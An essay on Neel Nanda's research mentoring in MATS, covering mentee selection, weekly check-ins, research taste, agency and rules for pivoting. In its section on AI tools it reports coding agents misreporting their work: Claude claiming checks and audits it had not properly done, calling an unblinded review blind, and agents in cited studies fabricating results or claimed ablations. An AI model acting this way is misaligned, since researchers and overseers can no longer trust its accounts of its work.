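# Neel Nanda on ownership and agency in research mentoring

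## What Nanda expects of mentees, and the programme they work in

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects the junior researchers he mentors to run their own projects. They plan the work, do it, and notice when a decision is needed. He spends his few hours with them on the decisions they cannot yet make well, such as which problem to take on or when to give one up.

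Mechanistic interpretability uses a neural network's internals to understand why it behaves as it does. Developers train these networks instead of writing them line by line, so they can know that a network performs well and still have little idea how. Nanda's team once hoped to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift towards problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI safe.

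Nanda started supervising early. In July 2025, when he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he was 26, had no PhD and had spent about four years in the field. He had joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research but ended up running the team after its lead stepped down. He had mentored about 50 people by the time of the interview. The count on MATS's current page for his group, *Neel Nanda*, is about 60.

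He does most of this through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors for several months of full-time work. Each mentor, or group of mentors, runs a "stream" with its own way of selecting and supervising mentees, whom MATS used to call "scholars" and now calls "fellows". According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's programme has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and each fellow gets at least an hour of mentor time a week. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and obstacles, so a fellow with a busy mentor still has somebody to talk to.

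Ownership here means responsibility for a project's direction, execution and result, including noticing when a decision is needed. Nanda more often uses the words "independently", "self-driven" and "autonomously". The mentor of another Google DeepMind stream is more explicit in the autumn 2026 MATS listings, saying that they propose projects, then expect mentees to "fully own the project" and consult as needed. Nanda sets out the structure of his stream and warns about independence in his application notice for 2025, describes whom he tries to select in the 80,000 Hours interview, and comes closest to stating the whole idea in an older post about career conversations.

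### From application to paper

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda set an application deadline of 29 August 2025 and described how a mentee would move through the round.

Applicants began by spending about 12 hours, and 20 at most, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. General learning beforehand did not count towards the limit. They then sent in a write-up, with up to two more hours to write its executive summary. Nanda offered a long list of suggested problems, but applicants had to choose a problem, decide what to try first and judge when the evidence was good enough to write down. Ideally, he would learn something new from an application that stated a hypothesis, presented evidence for and against it, and explained the result clearly.

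He also told applicants to use language models for any part of this, including the writing, because he wanted to see how people would do as researchers with the tools they would actually use. MATS generally forbids this, though, and may disqualify an applicant who lets a model write any of the central application unless a particular test allows it. Nanda still held applicants responsible for the quality of their code and prose, and he promised to reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

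About 32 applicants went on to the exploration phase, which was paid and ran online for five weeks. The first three weeks were part-time preparation. Participants chose how to divide their time between reading papers, building skills, going to talks and trying projects of a few days with one another. Nanda said the phase was worthwhile even for people who missed the scheduled events. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, and performance in it largely determined who continued.

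About eight people, a quarter of the group, then moved to Berkeley for a 12-week research phase, where they again worked in pairs and each pair wrote a paper. In this phase each pair had a regular check-in with Nanda for an hour and a half a week, with some support over Slack in between. The four pairs took up six hours of his week, which he described to 80,000 Hours as one evening. MATS expects mentees to do 40 hours of research a week, so the check-in fills less than 4% of their working week, or 18 hours over the whole phase, and they have to work without him for the rest.

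Mentees are also responsible for checking their own work. In the same interview, Nanda admitted that he often does not read their code and just hopes it is not full of bugs. A weekly conversation can expose a result that looks wrong, but a bug that produces a plausible number will probably go unnoticed unless the mentees look for it.

Many mentees stay on for an optional 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second, and Nanda says he is not very good at getting people to move on. At the time of the interview, he had about 16 mentees rather than eight.

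Mentees did not need to know the field already. In an earlier cohort, the eighth that MATS ran, five of Nanda's eight mentees had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started. Others have arrived with several good papers, and past mentees include undergraduates, professors and startup founders. In the eighth cohort, Nanda also helped eight to ten people who went no further than the exploration phase to write papers from their sprint projects, and five found other MATS mentors.

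### Earlier and later rounds

The filter was in use before 2025. MATS reported that in the winter of 2023–24, Nanda's mentees did a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, which informed the decision on who continued. Mentees in other streams had a series of discussions on AI safety strategy instead.

The round after August 2025 had the same format as before, with only the dates changed. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced a deadline of 23 December, followed by five weeks online from 2 February for about 32 people and 12 weeks in person from 1 June for about eight.

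It is less clear what happened after that. Nanda's stream appears again in MATS's autumn 2026 listings, for a main programme of ten weeks instead of twelve. In the same listings, Arthur Conmy, a former mentee of Nanda's who now has a separate stream, offers to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not take. That suggests the sprint was still running, but Conmy's summer entry had the same sentence, which may have been left in without review.

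For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS describes a central application. Candidates for empirical research first take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, then apply to particular streams and rank them. Mentors review those applications and often add interviews or work tests. MATS mentions no separate early round for Nanda. His 12-hour task may remain as one of the mentors' tests, or the central assessments may have replaced it. If they have, candidates would probably be tested less on finding a problem, which was a good part of Nanda's task, because standardised tests normally provide one.

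### What Nanda says about independence

In his list of reasons not to apply, Nanda warns that the exploration phase is "very self-driven and unstructured". He provides opportunities, resources and advice, and participants can collaborate with each other, but there is one of him and more than 30 of them, so they have to decide how to spend their time. He says this works very well for some people and poorly for others, but does not claim that those it suits badly are worse researchers.

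In the same notice, Nanda summarises what past mentees have told him. They find him motivating, invested in their projects, and good at attacking weak points in an idea and generating new ideas. They also say that he expects people to be able to work independently and that he can be fairly blunt. This feedback is second-hand and comes from people who got through the selection, but a mentor advertising for applicants has little reason to invent the comments about independence and bluntness.

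MATS asks for something similar. In its advice to 2026 applicants, it says it looks for people who can work independently while "seeking feedback strategically", and suggests that anyone who mainly wants a structured curriculum with clear assignments might reconsider. But in its general description of the programme, fellows develop their research directions with mentors and become more independent over the weeks. Nanda wants mentees to have much of that independence when they arrive. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked how a supervisor with so many people could help any of them in a few hours a week, Nanda answered in part that he tries to select people who can do "fairly well autonomously" and who are already decent at prioritisation and research taste, meaning good intuition for high-level research decisions.

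So Nanda's advice, as he practises it, depends on selecting mentees first. He has seen mentees run their own projects after an application task and a sprint had removed most of the people who would have struggled. His results provide little evidence about what would happen if a supervisor gave the same freedom to a beginner picked at random.

### What he selects for

Nanda has published more than one list of what he wants in an application. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page of mentor profiles from 2024 or a little later, his entry has a fairly long one, in the first person. The notice of August 2025 has a list that fits in a sentence. Set side by side, with the nearest matches on the same row:

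| Earlier list | August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Empirical truth-seeking | Truth-seeking |
| Scepticism | Scepticism |
| Practicality | Pragmatism |
| Clear presentation of findings | Clear writing |
| Shared research taste | Good taste |
| Agency and creativity | – |
| Intuitive reasoning about models | – |
| Enthusiasm and curiosity | – |
| – | Technical skill |

Agency is the missing row that matters most here. Nanda elsewhere defines it as doing what is needed to achieve your goals, including stepping off default paths. In the earlier list, it meant willingness to try a lot of things, to come up with interesting experiments and to "get yourself unstuck". Nanda wrote that an applicant could show it by proposing a good experiment he had not thought of. This tests creativity better than it tests getting unstuck, which is hard to see in a finished write-up.

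There is little reason to read much into the disappearance, because the 2025 list only summarises a longer explanation in the application document. The process still tests for the trait, since someone who cannot get unstuck alone will have a hard time finishing 12 hours of research on a problem nobody assigned, or two weeks of research with a partner.

The change in "taste" is more revealing. The earlier list put it near the end as a fuzzy criterion. Nanda wanted mentees who found the same research questions exciting as he did, but he advised applicants not to optimise for this. By 2025 taste had moved into the main list and meant "choosing interesting problems and making good decisions". He still preferred applications close to his interests, but the criterion now concerned the quality of the applicant's own decisions, which a mentor has to rely on for the 38 and a half hours a week between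 check-ins.

### Who drives the conversation

Nanda comes closest to stating the whole approach in *Things That Make Me Enjoy Giving Career Advice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He writes that in his ideal mentoring conversation, the other person knows what they want and asks for it, so he can react and doesn't need to lead. He was writing about a single call with a stranger who wants to work on AI safety, not the weekly supervision of a paper, though he expected much of the advice to apply to other kinds of mentoring.

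Mentees do most of the preparation for calls. Nanda suggests they write a list of concrete questions beforehand, or a document with the background and main uncertainties that he can read and comment on during the call. He would rather have two one-hour calls with no preparation on his side than one call that he has to spend an hour preparing for. He thinks he cares less than most mentors about whether mentees have read all the obvious material. He uses "homework" to mean knowing what they are unsure about and how they want to be helped.

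He also asks people to describe their current plan or give their best guess at the answer before he gives his view, even if they feel foolish, so that he has something to correct. He then wants them to push back, because they know their situation better than he does and some of his advice will be wrong. If they nod along to a point that made no sense to them, they waste the call. He expects about 90% of such a conversation to be "kinda useless" and the rest to be very valuable, and he wants the mentee to steer towards the valuable part because they usually have a better idea of where it is.

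## Why the mentor's time goes to judgement calls

Coding and running experiments fill most of a mentee's week, but a newcomer can get good at them fairly quickly without much help. Learning to judge which experiment is worth running takes much longer, yet someone who has learned it can often give an answer in minutes. Nanda spends his check-ins on these judgement calls because that is how a mentor with very little time can do the most good.

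### The argument step by step

A pair of mentees put 80 hours a week into their project, or 960 over the 12-week research phase. Nanda's 18 hours of check-ins are about 2% of that. If he spent them writing code, he would add little to the pair's work, even if he were twice as fast as they are. But talking them out of a direction that would have taken another week to fail saves them 80 hours, more than four times the length of all his check-ins in the phase.

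Nanda told 80,000 Hours that mentees spend most of their time writing code. He has no time to write it for them, but they also need him less with this work, because code gives good feedback. They can usually see within minutes or hours whether it runs and whether a plot looks sensible, so they can make and correct dozens of mistakes between check-ins.

Research taste is harder to practise. In the part of his series *My research process* on taste, Nanda uses the term for picking good problems and for any other open-ended decision in a project, such as whether an odd result deserves a closer look or whether a planned experiment will settle anything. Taste combines gut feeling, a view of which problems matter, and knowledge of the field, which lets a researcher explain a gut feeling or overrule it.

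Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with examples. The examples come slowly, because a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was good. He sorts research skills roughly by how long the feedback takes:

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
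| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to pivot (drop a direction and start another); spotting a bad idea before working on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda advises beginners to learn the quick skills first and to "cheat" on the slow ones, for example by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Someone who finishes two projects a year finds out only twice a year whether they chose well, so a 12-week programme is far too short to learn to choose projects by trial and error. A mentor who already has that skill can help them choose in a conversation.

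Arthur Conmy reports a similar difference in his own stream, writing in the MATS listing that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. Conmy was Nanda's mentee, though, so his view isn't very independent of Nanda's.

A mentor can't leave everything in the table's top row to the mentees. Nanda marks some parts of these quick skills as slow to learn, including finding subtle bugs and noticing when a result doesn't support the claim drawn from it. A mentee may need months of experience to see why an experiment that took an hour to run proves nothing.

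Giving advice also takes little time only if the mentor can quickly understand the state of the project. If Nanda had to spend the first hour of a check-in working out what the pair had done, he would have half an hour left for the decisions. So the preparation he asks for before career calls matters for check-ins too.

### What the mentor does

At the start of a project, Nanda can suggest problems so mentees don't have to begin with the hardest skill. Later he helps them choose between experiments and promising directions. He also presses them to pivot when a direction isn't working, which he considers one of the most valuable things he does. People who have worked on an idea for a month are badly placed to judge whether to continue with it.

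He helps design experiments that would distinguish one explanation from another, and says when the evidence is strong enough to move on. He "red-teams" results, looking for ways they could be wrong, especially ones the mentees are too close to the work to see. He points to earlier papers and to the standard comparisons readers will expect. When it is time to write, he helps the pair work out their main claim and how to present it.

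Nanda also points out skills that mentees lack and hadn't recognised as skills. Mentees can't put these on an agenda themselves, because someone who has never thought of reading through their data as a research skill won't ask whether they do enough of it.

Mentors help in some ways that have little to do with taste. Many mentees work better when they have to show their progress to someone, and a good reference helps them get a job. When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. It is hard to tell how much of that came from his judgement and how much from the deadline.

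### An invented check-in

Suppose a pair in their fourth week have trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. It is right 94% of the time on their own test set but only 61% on another group's test set, where guessing would score 50%. Before the check-in, they send their mentor a page with both numbers, some randomly chosen examples from each set, and their plan to spend two weeks collecting more training data.

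They want to know whether the drop means the probe learned something other than lying, and whether more data is the right response. They also ask how long to keep going if the second number doesn't improve. These questions belong in the check-in because they could lose weeks to a wrong answer and have no quick way to check it.

The mentor reads the examples and notices that nearly all the lies in the pair's own data are longer than the true statements. He suggests they first test how well length alone predicts the label, which takes an afternoon. He also asks how the probe compares with asking the model whether it lied. They agree that if length explains most of the 94%, the pair will rebuild the dataset, try for one more week, and then decide whether to pivot.

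The same week, their training script keeps running out of memory, they don't know which layer of the model to read from, and they disagree about the layout of the main figure. They should keep all of this out of the check-in. They can look up the memory error, and the figure can wait until they have a result. Even the choice of layer, which sounds more like a matter for an expert, doesn't need an experienced opinion, because they can try every layer overnight.

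### Why mentees should make the decisions at all

So far, the argument gives no reason for mentees to own their projects. If the mentor is better at choosing problems and knowing when to give up, the same premises would support him making all the important decisions and having the mentees carry them out.

Nanda says mentees can lean on a good mentor for prioritisation at first, and in *My research process* he calls it normal to rely heavily on outside guidance early in a career. He thinks deferring to a mentor on uncertain decisions can be very valuable for people prone to analysis paralysis, who keep weighing options and never pick one.

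One reason to let mentees make decisions anyway is that many come up between check-ins, and a pair who waited for the next check-in each time would waste much of the week. But that only justifies handing over small or urgent decisions. The larger reason is that Nanda wants mentees to become good researchers, and sees his job as both lending them his taste and helping them develop their own. If they only carry out his decisions, they may write a good paper and still be unable to choose the next project without him.

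Nanda recommends exercises that let mentees practise making decisions without suffering the consequences of every mistake. Before a meeting, they write down their questions and predict what the mentor will say and why. They then ask the questions and, if an answer surprises them, try to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. They can do the same when the mentor makes a suggestion or asks a question they hadn't expected.

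A second exercise is for choosing projects. Mentees spend at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas, then score each out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores. The mentee and mentor discuss why any scores are far apart. Nanda credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with inspiring his exercises for research taste.

He also strongly recommends that mentees repeat the mentor's reasoning back in their own words and ask what they missed. He calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. This reveals when a mentee agrees with a recommendation but has misunderstood the reason for it, and so would apply it wrongly next time.

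Nanda uses a machine learning term, "supervised data", for the mentor's answers, meaning examples with the right answer attached. He contrasts them with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and finds out later how well they went. A pair who bring five questions a week would get 60 answers over 12 weeks, but they would learn from the project itself only once, near the end, whether they chose it well.

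However, the mentor's answers are opinions. Nanda claims only a "decent hit rate" for his own intuitive recommendations, and warns that many mentors have poor research taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. A mentee who learns to predict a mentor perfectly will also learn the mentor's mistakes. The exercises work best if mentees keep their predictions and later compare their own and the mentor's answers with what happened.

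Mentees sometimes also need to pursue an idea that turns out to be wrong. According to Nanda, people generally develop conviction about research ideas well before their intuitions are any good. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and don't engage well with criticism, and he finds that it helps them to see some of those ideas fail. In a throwaway project, this takes only a few days. But two weeks on an idea that fails would take up a sixth of the research phase, so Nanda has to weigh what a mentee would learn from the failure against the paper they are trying to finish.

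### Two objections

Mentees who are new to research may fail to raise an important decision at the check-in because they mistake it for a detail. Nanda's discussion of truth-seeking in *My research process* supports this worry. He writes that insufficient scepticism "doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside" and just feels like doing research.

The weekly check-in limits the damage from bad decisions by giving the mentor a regular chance to spot them before the pair build much on them. A mentee in another MATS stream, from January to March 2026, described how discouraging it was to learn at the weekly meeting that they had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. Losing two months would have been much worse.

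This only works if the mentor sees enough to notice the problem. In the invented example, the mentor found the difference in length because the pair sent raw examples as well as questions. If they had sent only the two percentages, he might have agreed that they needed more data. So I would not limit the agenda to the mentees' questions. The mentor should also ask to see things they consider settled.

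The other objection is that mentors can miss errors in work they never see, such as the code, which Nanda often doesn't read. His advice to mentees should help. He tells them to assume a result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be especially suspicious of exciting results. He also tells them to read their data and to publish randomly selected examples so that readers can check for cherry-picking.

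None of this is an independent check, because the people looking for the error are the ones who made it. Nanda doesn't claim that his supervision solves the problem. He has written that he is sure at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is "substantially false", and he tells readers not to trust a paper just because a well-known researcher's name is on it.

Nanda could read more code, but a serious review might use up several check-ins. It would take less of his time to have one member of each pair reproduce the main result without looking at the other's code. That would catch many ordinary bugs, though not a flawed idea that both share. Without a check like this, I think the objection largely stands. Nanda's way of working lets him supervise more projects, but he knows less about each.

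### What AI tools change

In 2025 Nanda was already encouraging the use of language models well beyond the application task. He had noticed a striking improvement in his mentees over about six months and attributed a good part of it to better models. His advice was mostly about getting honest feedback from the models, since they tend to flatter the user.

His main trick is to word the request so that a model pleases the user by criticizing the work. A mentee pretends that someone else wrote it and asks for help giving that person blunt feedback. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he tried this on one of his own blog posts, the response had sections titled "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". For factual questions, he suggests giving one model's answer to a second model, ideally from another company, and telling it that the answer seems to contain flaws. The second model may invent some,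 but he prefers that to missing real ones.

He was less hopeful about using models to attack a research hypothesis, which he said probably wouldn't work but might help. If a model had written most of the code, he recommended that mentees re-implement key experiments by hand before writing up. He expected his advice on learning with models to go out of date fast, and developers have since replaced the models he recommended.

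Agents that run whole experiments have made the checking harder. The mentee from early 2026 mentioned above found that Claude, Anthropic's model, often said it had done checks that it hadn't done properly. When asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, it would name the behaviour in the title of the file it gave the reviewer, such as "examples-of-sycophancy", and then report that the review had been blind. It would also claim to have audited a dataset when it had only searched for likely words and hadn't read the responses. The mentee recognised this as a consistent problem only quite late in the programme, and had not tried other companies' models on the same tasks.

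This is one person's experience, but researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews several studies, including MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure may not hold for current agents. *Beyond fabrication* also notes that most such evidence relies on expert review or a single language model acting as judge. In interpretability, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (removing a component to see what changes) when their code showed they had not.

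These failures weaken Nanda's premise that mentees could learn to run experiments alone because mistakes showed up quickly. An agent can fix the crash, produce a neat plot and write a confident summary, so the mentee may never see the sign that something was wrong. Software tests don't fully solve this. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that tests can show that code behaves as the test requires, but a researcher needs to know that it supports the scientific claim.

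So mentees now have to establish what their agents did as well as whether the result makes sense. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists mismatches to look for, including code that never runs and reported performance better than the code produces. A mentee can check for these by tracing each important number back to a saved output and confirming that the claimed experiment ran. They should also read a random sample of the data themselves. A second model can help if it has the code and outputs, but it can't verify which steps happened from the first model's summary alone.

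The risk for the mentor grows too. If neither Nanda nor the mentees read the code, the three of them spend the check-in discussing an agent's account of its own work.

Agents also change how often mentees have to decide things. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how agents have changed his work. Papailiopoulos used to run a rough first test of an idea himself or ask a student to do it. Now he can give the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and get a first answer after a few days of computing, with almost no human effort.

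A pair with the same tools can test more ideas between check-ins, so they have more results to interpret and more decisions about whether to continue or pivot, while Nanda's 18 hours stay fixed. This makes his advice to put off learning taste harder to follow, because mentees spend less of their week on the skills they were supposed to learn first.

Better models could also change what mentees need from Nanda. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were good at junior-level work but quite bad at matching experts, which left the judgement calls to the mentor. If a model could identify dead-end research directions as accurately as Nanda, mentees would have much less reason to save that question for the check-in.

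## What Nanda means by agency, and how a mentee exercises it

Nanda gives his fullest account of agency in *What's Stopping You?*, an October 2021 blog post offering life advice to a general audience. He describes agency as doing what is needed to achieve your goals. He admits this sounds trivial, since anyone with a goal presumably tries to reach it, but he thinks people mostly try in whatever way is normal around them and miss better ways without realising it.

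Nanda's main example is his own career. As an undergraduate he had long planned to stay for a fourth year and a master's, as most of his friends were doing, and then take a maths PhD or a job in finance. Instead, he left and did three consecutive internships in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He found the decision surprisingly hard, though he expects it would have been easy for some people.

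Nanda describes agency as a messy bundle of skills and picks out six. Of the research examples below, only the one for ambition is his.

| Part | What Nanda means | In a research project |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and avoiding defaults | Seeing where norms and expectations constrain you, and being willing to break them | Asking why the project uses the method everyone else uses |
| Finding opportunities | Looking for chances, or making them, without waiting for them to turn up | Writing to someone whose data would settle a question |
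| Intentionality | Keeping the goal in mind and checking that your actions serve it | Dropping an experiment whose result would change nothing |
| Taking action | Turning vague intentions into something done | Running a rough test today |
| Ambition | Thinking bigger than feels natural, and actually trying | Working on one of the field's most important problems |
| Not being a bystander | Asking whether you could fix a problem, even if it isn't your job | Repairing a bad dataset that both partners complain about |

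Nanda treats choosing your goals as a separate skill, though he calls the boundary fuzzy because people absorb goals from those around them. A mentee could easily do this. Nanda tells applicants that the typical mentee publishes at a top machine learning conference, so a newcomer may aim for a conference paper without asking whether that is their own goal.

He also distinguishes agency from nonconformity. Working hard for exams is often the conformist choice, but a student who needs good grades for the job they want shows agency by doing it. Someone who rejects a default merely because it is a default is still letting it determine what they do.

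Effort isn't enough for agency either. Nanda compares a student who works hard at rereading their notes with one who learns the same material with half the effort by spaced repetition, which means testing yourself at growing intervals. The first student has more willpower but less agency. Nanda would also see less agency in the first student than in one who realises they don't care about the course and drops it.

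### Whether people can learn it

Nanda measures agency against a person's own defaults. In his view, a socially anxious introvert who decides to throw a party shows far more agency than a confident extrovert who throws one every weekend. By this standard, a mentor can't judge agency by how bold someone looks. A student who has always deferred to teachers may show more agency by telling a mentor that his suggestion doesn't fit the data than a former startup founder does by starting a new project.

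Nanda calls agency a hard but trainable skill, and he trains it by practice, starting with things as small as getting up to refill the water jug. With small actions, you quickly find out whether the idea was good and can enjoy it if it was. He also suggests counting any attempt as progress at first, to reduce the fear of failure. He finds it easier to learn to act first and become more selective later than to learn both at once.

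In Nanda's experience, one-to-one conversation is by far the best way to teach someone agency. He finds out what they want and what is holding them back, suggests a different approach, checks that they really want to do it, and helps them make the intention concrete. This is the closest the essay comes to discussing mentoring, and he warns that most kinds of mentorship won't teach agency.

His evidence comes mainly from his own life, and some readers doubt that the skill can be trained. In *What's the concrete plan to become an incredibly agentic person?*, a LessWrong user complains that an earlier post of Nanda's was very broad and "not especially actionable". The user can't see how to test for agency, since much of it is spotting opportunities that others miss, and suggests it may be a rare trait that nobody can train. If so, the user argues, AI safety should create roles and training programmes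 that need very little of it. Nanda replied that this was a hard problem and linked to *What's Stopping You?*. That essay makes more concrete suggestions, such as weekly reviews, but doesn't explain how readers could measure whether they have improved.

One employer who commented on Nanda's earlier post weighs agency heavily in hiring because it is so hard to teach. Nanda can also select for agency while calling it trainable, because someone might learn it over several years but make little progress in a 12-week research phase.

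### "You can just do things"

In the earlier post, written during an experiment in daily blogging, Nanda argued that people focus too much on finding the best plan and too little on acting. He would know for a long time that he didn't exercise enough or didn't enjoy his courses, but it never occurred to him to ask what he was going to do about it. His solution was to make acting part of his identity. When he agonised over a small choice, he would ask which option would bring him closer to the person he wanted to be, instead of which was right. A poor choice would do little harm, and he would have built the habit of acting by the time a valuable opportunity came up.

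A commenter warned that a reader might start tackling every problem they notice, run out of time, resolve to tackle only the worthwhile ones, and end up shrugging off most of them again. Nanda agreed that people could overcommit and burn out, but he thought most people err so far towards inaction that a push to act was unlikely to make them overshoot. He accepted that some people need the opposite advice, didn't know how to write for both groups, and admitted that he lives in a bubble. In the 2021 essay, Nanda writes that, as a precaution, he fills in a form before taking on any new commitment, estimating the time and effort it will take.

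Asked for one general piece of advice at the end of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that "you can just do things". As a perfectionist, he had to learn this, and he did so by challenging himself to write a blog post a day for a month. Through that he met his partner and produced some of the writing that helped build his field. He also once filmed himself reading a famous interpretability paper for three hours and posted the video unedited. About 30,000 people watched it.

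Nanda picked these examples from attempts that worked, and he attributes his success mostly to luck. He does advise saying yes to scary things only "so long as the downside is pretty low". When he took over the DeepMind team, the worst he foresaw was doing the job badly and stepping down. In the 2021 essay he warns that some people have too much agency and can really hurt themselves if they don't check for risk, for example by trying a lot of drugs without knowing how to do it safely. By the same test, a mentee can freely try an odd experiment but should talk to the mentor before publishing a startling claim.

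Nanda didn't coin the phrase "you can just do things", which was already a popular slogan when he used it on the podcast. Steve Jobs expressed a similar idea in a 1995 interview, and a tweet from October 2020 used the exact words as advice for people who felt bad. Nanda's 2021 essay has "you can do things and influence the world", without the "just". A Substack writer used the full phrase as a title in February 2022, and it spread on Twitter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted it in December 2024 and got about 25,000 likes.

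Other writers define agency more loosely. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview about her book on the subject, Hall defines it as the capacity to see and act on all the "degrees of freedom that life offers". This is close to Nanda's idea of noticing defaults and taking action, but it doesn't mention a goal. A short forum post, *people overcomplicate or mythicize "agency"*, reduces it to noticing something useful that nobody is doing and doing it. A mentee who followed that definition could spend a week tidying shared code without advancing their own project.

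In *Against the Agency-Maxxing Industrial Complex*, the pseudonymous blogger humaninvariant says that the whole genre of posts about agency does harm. The blogger thinks such posts are popular because readers briefly imagine themselves living far better lives, but that most readers then go on as before and blame themselves for it. The blogger had written a post of this kind partly to test the theory, and it went viral, which is some evidence that the formula attracts readers. The evidence for harm is mostly the blogger's own experience of slipping back. Even if the criticism is right about essays, it applies less to mentoring, because a mentee has to tell somebody every week what they did.

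humaninvariant also rejects Hall's view that people show agency in some parts of life and not in others, and thinks truly agentic people show it everywhere. A commenter answered that plenty of top AI researchers and chief executives can't dress well. For a mentor choosing mentees, the dispute has a practical side. If Hall is right, an applicant's bold career moves reveal little about what they will do when an experiment fails. Nanda's application task avoids the problem, since he sees how people behave in research itself.

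### Agency, ownership and working alone

Agency was once one of Nanda's selection criteria, but his essays on it don't discuss how to supervise research. Reading his life advice as an account of what he wants from mentees is therefore an interpretation.

On that reading, ownership is a responsibility that a mentor can hand over at the start of a project, and the mentee needs agency to use it well. Working alone just means rarely talking to other people. Some invented cases show how a mentee can do or have one of these without the others.

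Nanda includes knowing when to ask for help among the skills of a productive researcher. Suppose a mentee spends a morning failing to reproduce a published result. She checks the obvious causes, then emails the paper's first author to ask which version of the model they used, and has the answer by evening. She still owns the project, and asking was the quickest way to get what she needed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people should write to first authors more often, since they usually have more time than the senior academic listed last. He is also much more likely to answer an email himself if he can do it within a minute.

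Asking for help can become a reflex, though. An anonymous writer who had posted about being "unstoppably agentic" later wrote that they had got into the habit of wondering who could help before trying to solve a problem themselves, even when a bicycle chain came off.

Another mentee spends three weeks alone trying to get a method to work. He stays late, reads 20 papers and tells nobody that he has learned nothing since the fourth day. He is very independent and has full responsibility for the project, but he doesn't notice that he could choose to stop. Like the student who rereads notes, he hasn't checked whether his effort is helping.

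A mentee can also be too obedient. Suppose she carries out every suggestion her mentor makes at their check-ins, even after a new result contradicts the reason for one of them. The mentor is then directing the project while spending an hour and a half a week on it, perhaps without realising it. Nanda tells researchers to feel free to deviate from a mentor's advice, since their knowledge of their own problem can outweigh even a very senior researcher's better instincts.

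A mentee can follow every suggestion and still show agency if she thinks each one through and agrees with it. In the 2021 essay, Nanda distinguishes doing something "because someone told me to" from wanting to carry out another person's idea.

### Deciding without a mentor

In his advice to newcomers, Nanda gives rules for making the decisions a mentor would otherwise help with. He wrote them mostly for people without a mentor, but a mentee can also use them between check-ins.

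Once beginners have done a few throwaway projects, Nanda recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they spend an hour or two reviewing what they learned and what they would do differently, then decide whether to continue. By default, they should pivot unless the project feels truly promising. A pair in the 12-week research phase can't pivot after every sprint and still write a paper, so this default is most useful in their first few weeks. Nanda expects people to stay with a good project once they find one.

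Within a sprint he sets shorter limits:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before an experiment of over 30 minutes | Look for a faster way to get the information |
| Every hour or two | Ask whether you are making progress |
| After five hours without learning anything new | Probably try a different approach |
| After two days without learning anything new | Seriously consider a pivot |
| Whenever you feel stuck | Set a five-minute timer and list things you could do |

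In throwaway projects, Nanda shortens the five hours to two. Suppose a mentee wants to know why a model refuses harmless requests. If they plot the model's internal activity for five hours and learn nothing, they might read 50 of the refusals instead. If they still know nothing new after two days, they should ask whether to study refusals at all.

Nanda thinks feeling stuck is largely due to a lack of skill. During the five minutes, people can list directions to try, things they are curious about, or possible explanations for what confuses them. He also recommends open-ended techniques that give them a lot to look at, such as reading the model's outputs or changing the prompt.

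A failed experiment can still count as learning if it rules out an explanation. But this makes the limits easy to evade, because someone attached to an idea can nearly always name something they learned. Nanda's suggestion to write down why an experiment is the right next step, and check later whether it was, helps prevent this. A mentee who wrote on Monday that they would drop the idea if the effect vanished in a larger model will find it harder on Wednesday to call that result a useful lesson and carry on.

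The limits also depend on experiments being quick, as they commonly are in interpretability. If training a model takes three days, a mentee can't learn much from it in five hours. In that case, Nanda recommends trying things first on the smallest possible model or a small amount of data, and asking how you could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed.

People can also pivot too much. Nanda warns beginners not to flit between ideas so quickly that they never learn to get themselves unstuck. He advises them to separate deciding from doing by setting regular times to question the plan and just following it in between.

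Some mentees need to give up sooner and others need to stop dithering, and they may not know which group they are in. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. Someone who changes direction every three days may well take the rule about pivoting as encouragement, so a mentor who has watched them work for a few weeks should tell them to ignore it.

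## How other mentors share control, and what the evidence shows

Mentors in the same programme disagree about how much to leave to mentees. After a summer as a MATS mentee, Raymond D (2023) described the differences in *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*. Some mentors want an engineer to run their experiments, some want an assistant to help develop their ideas, and others want someone who will find their own line of research in the mentor's area. Mentors also differ in how often they are around, whether they comment on drafts, how bluntly they criticise and how hard they expect people to work.

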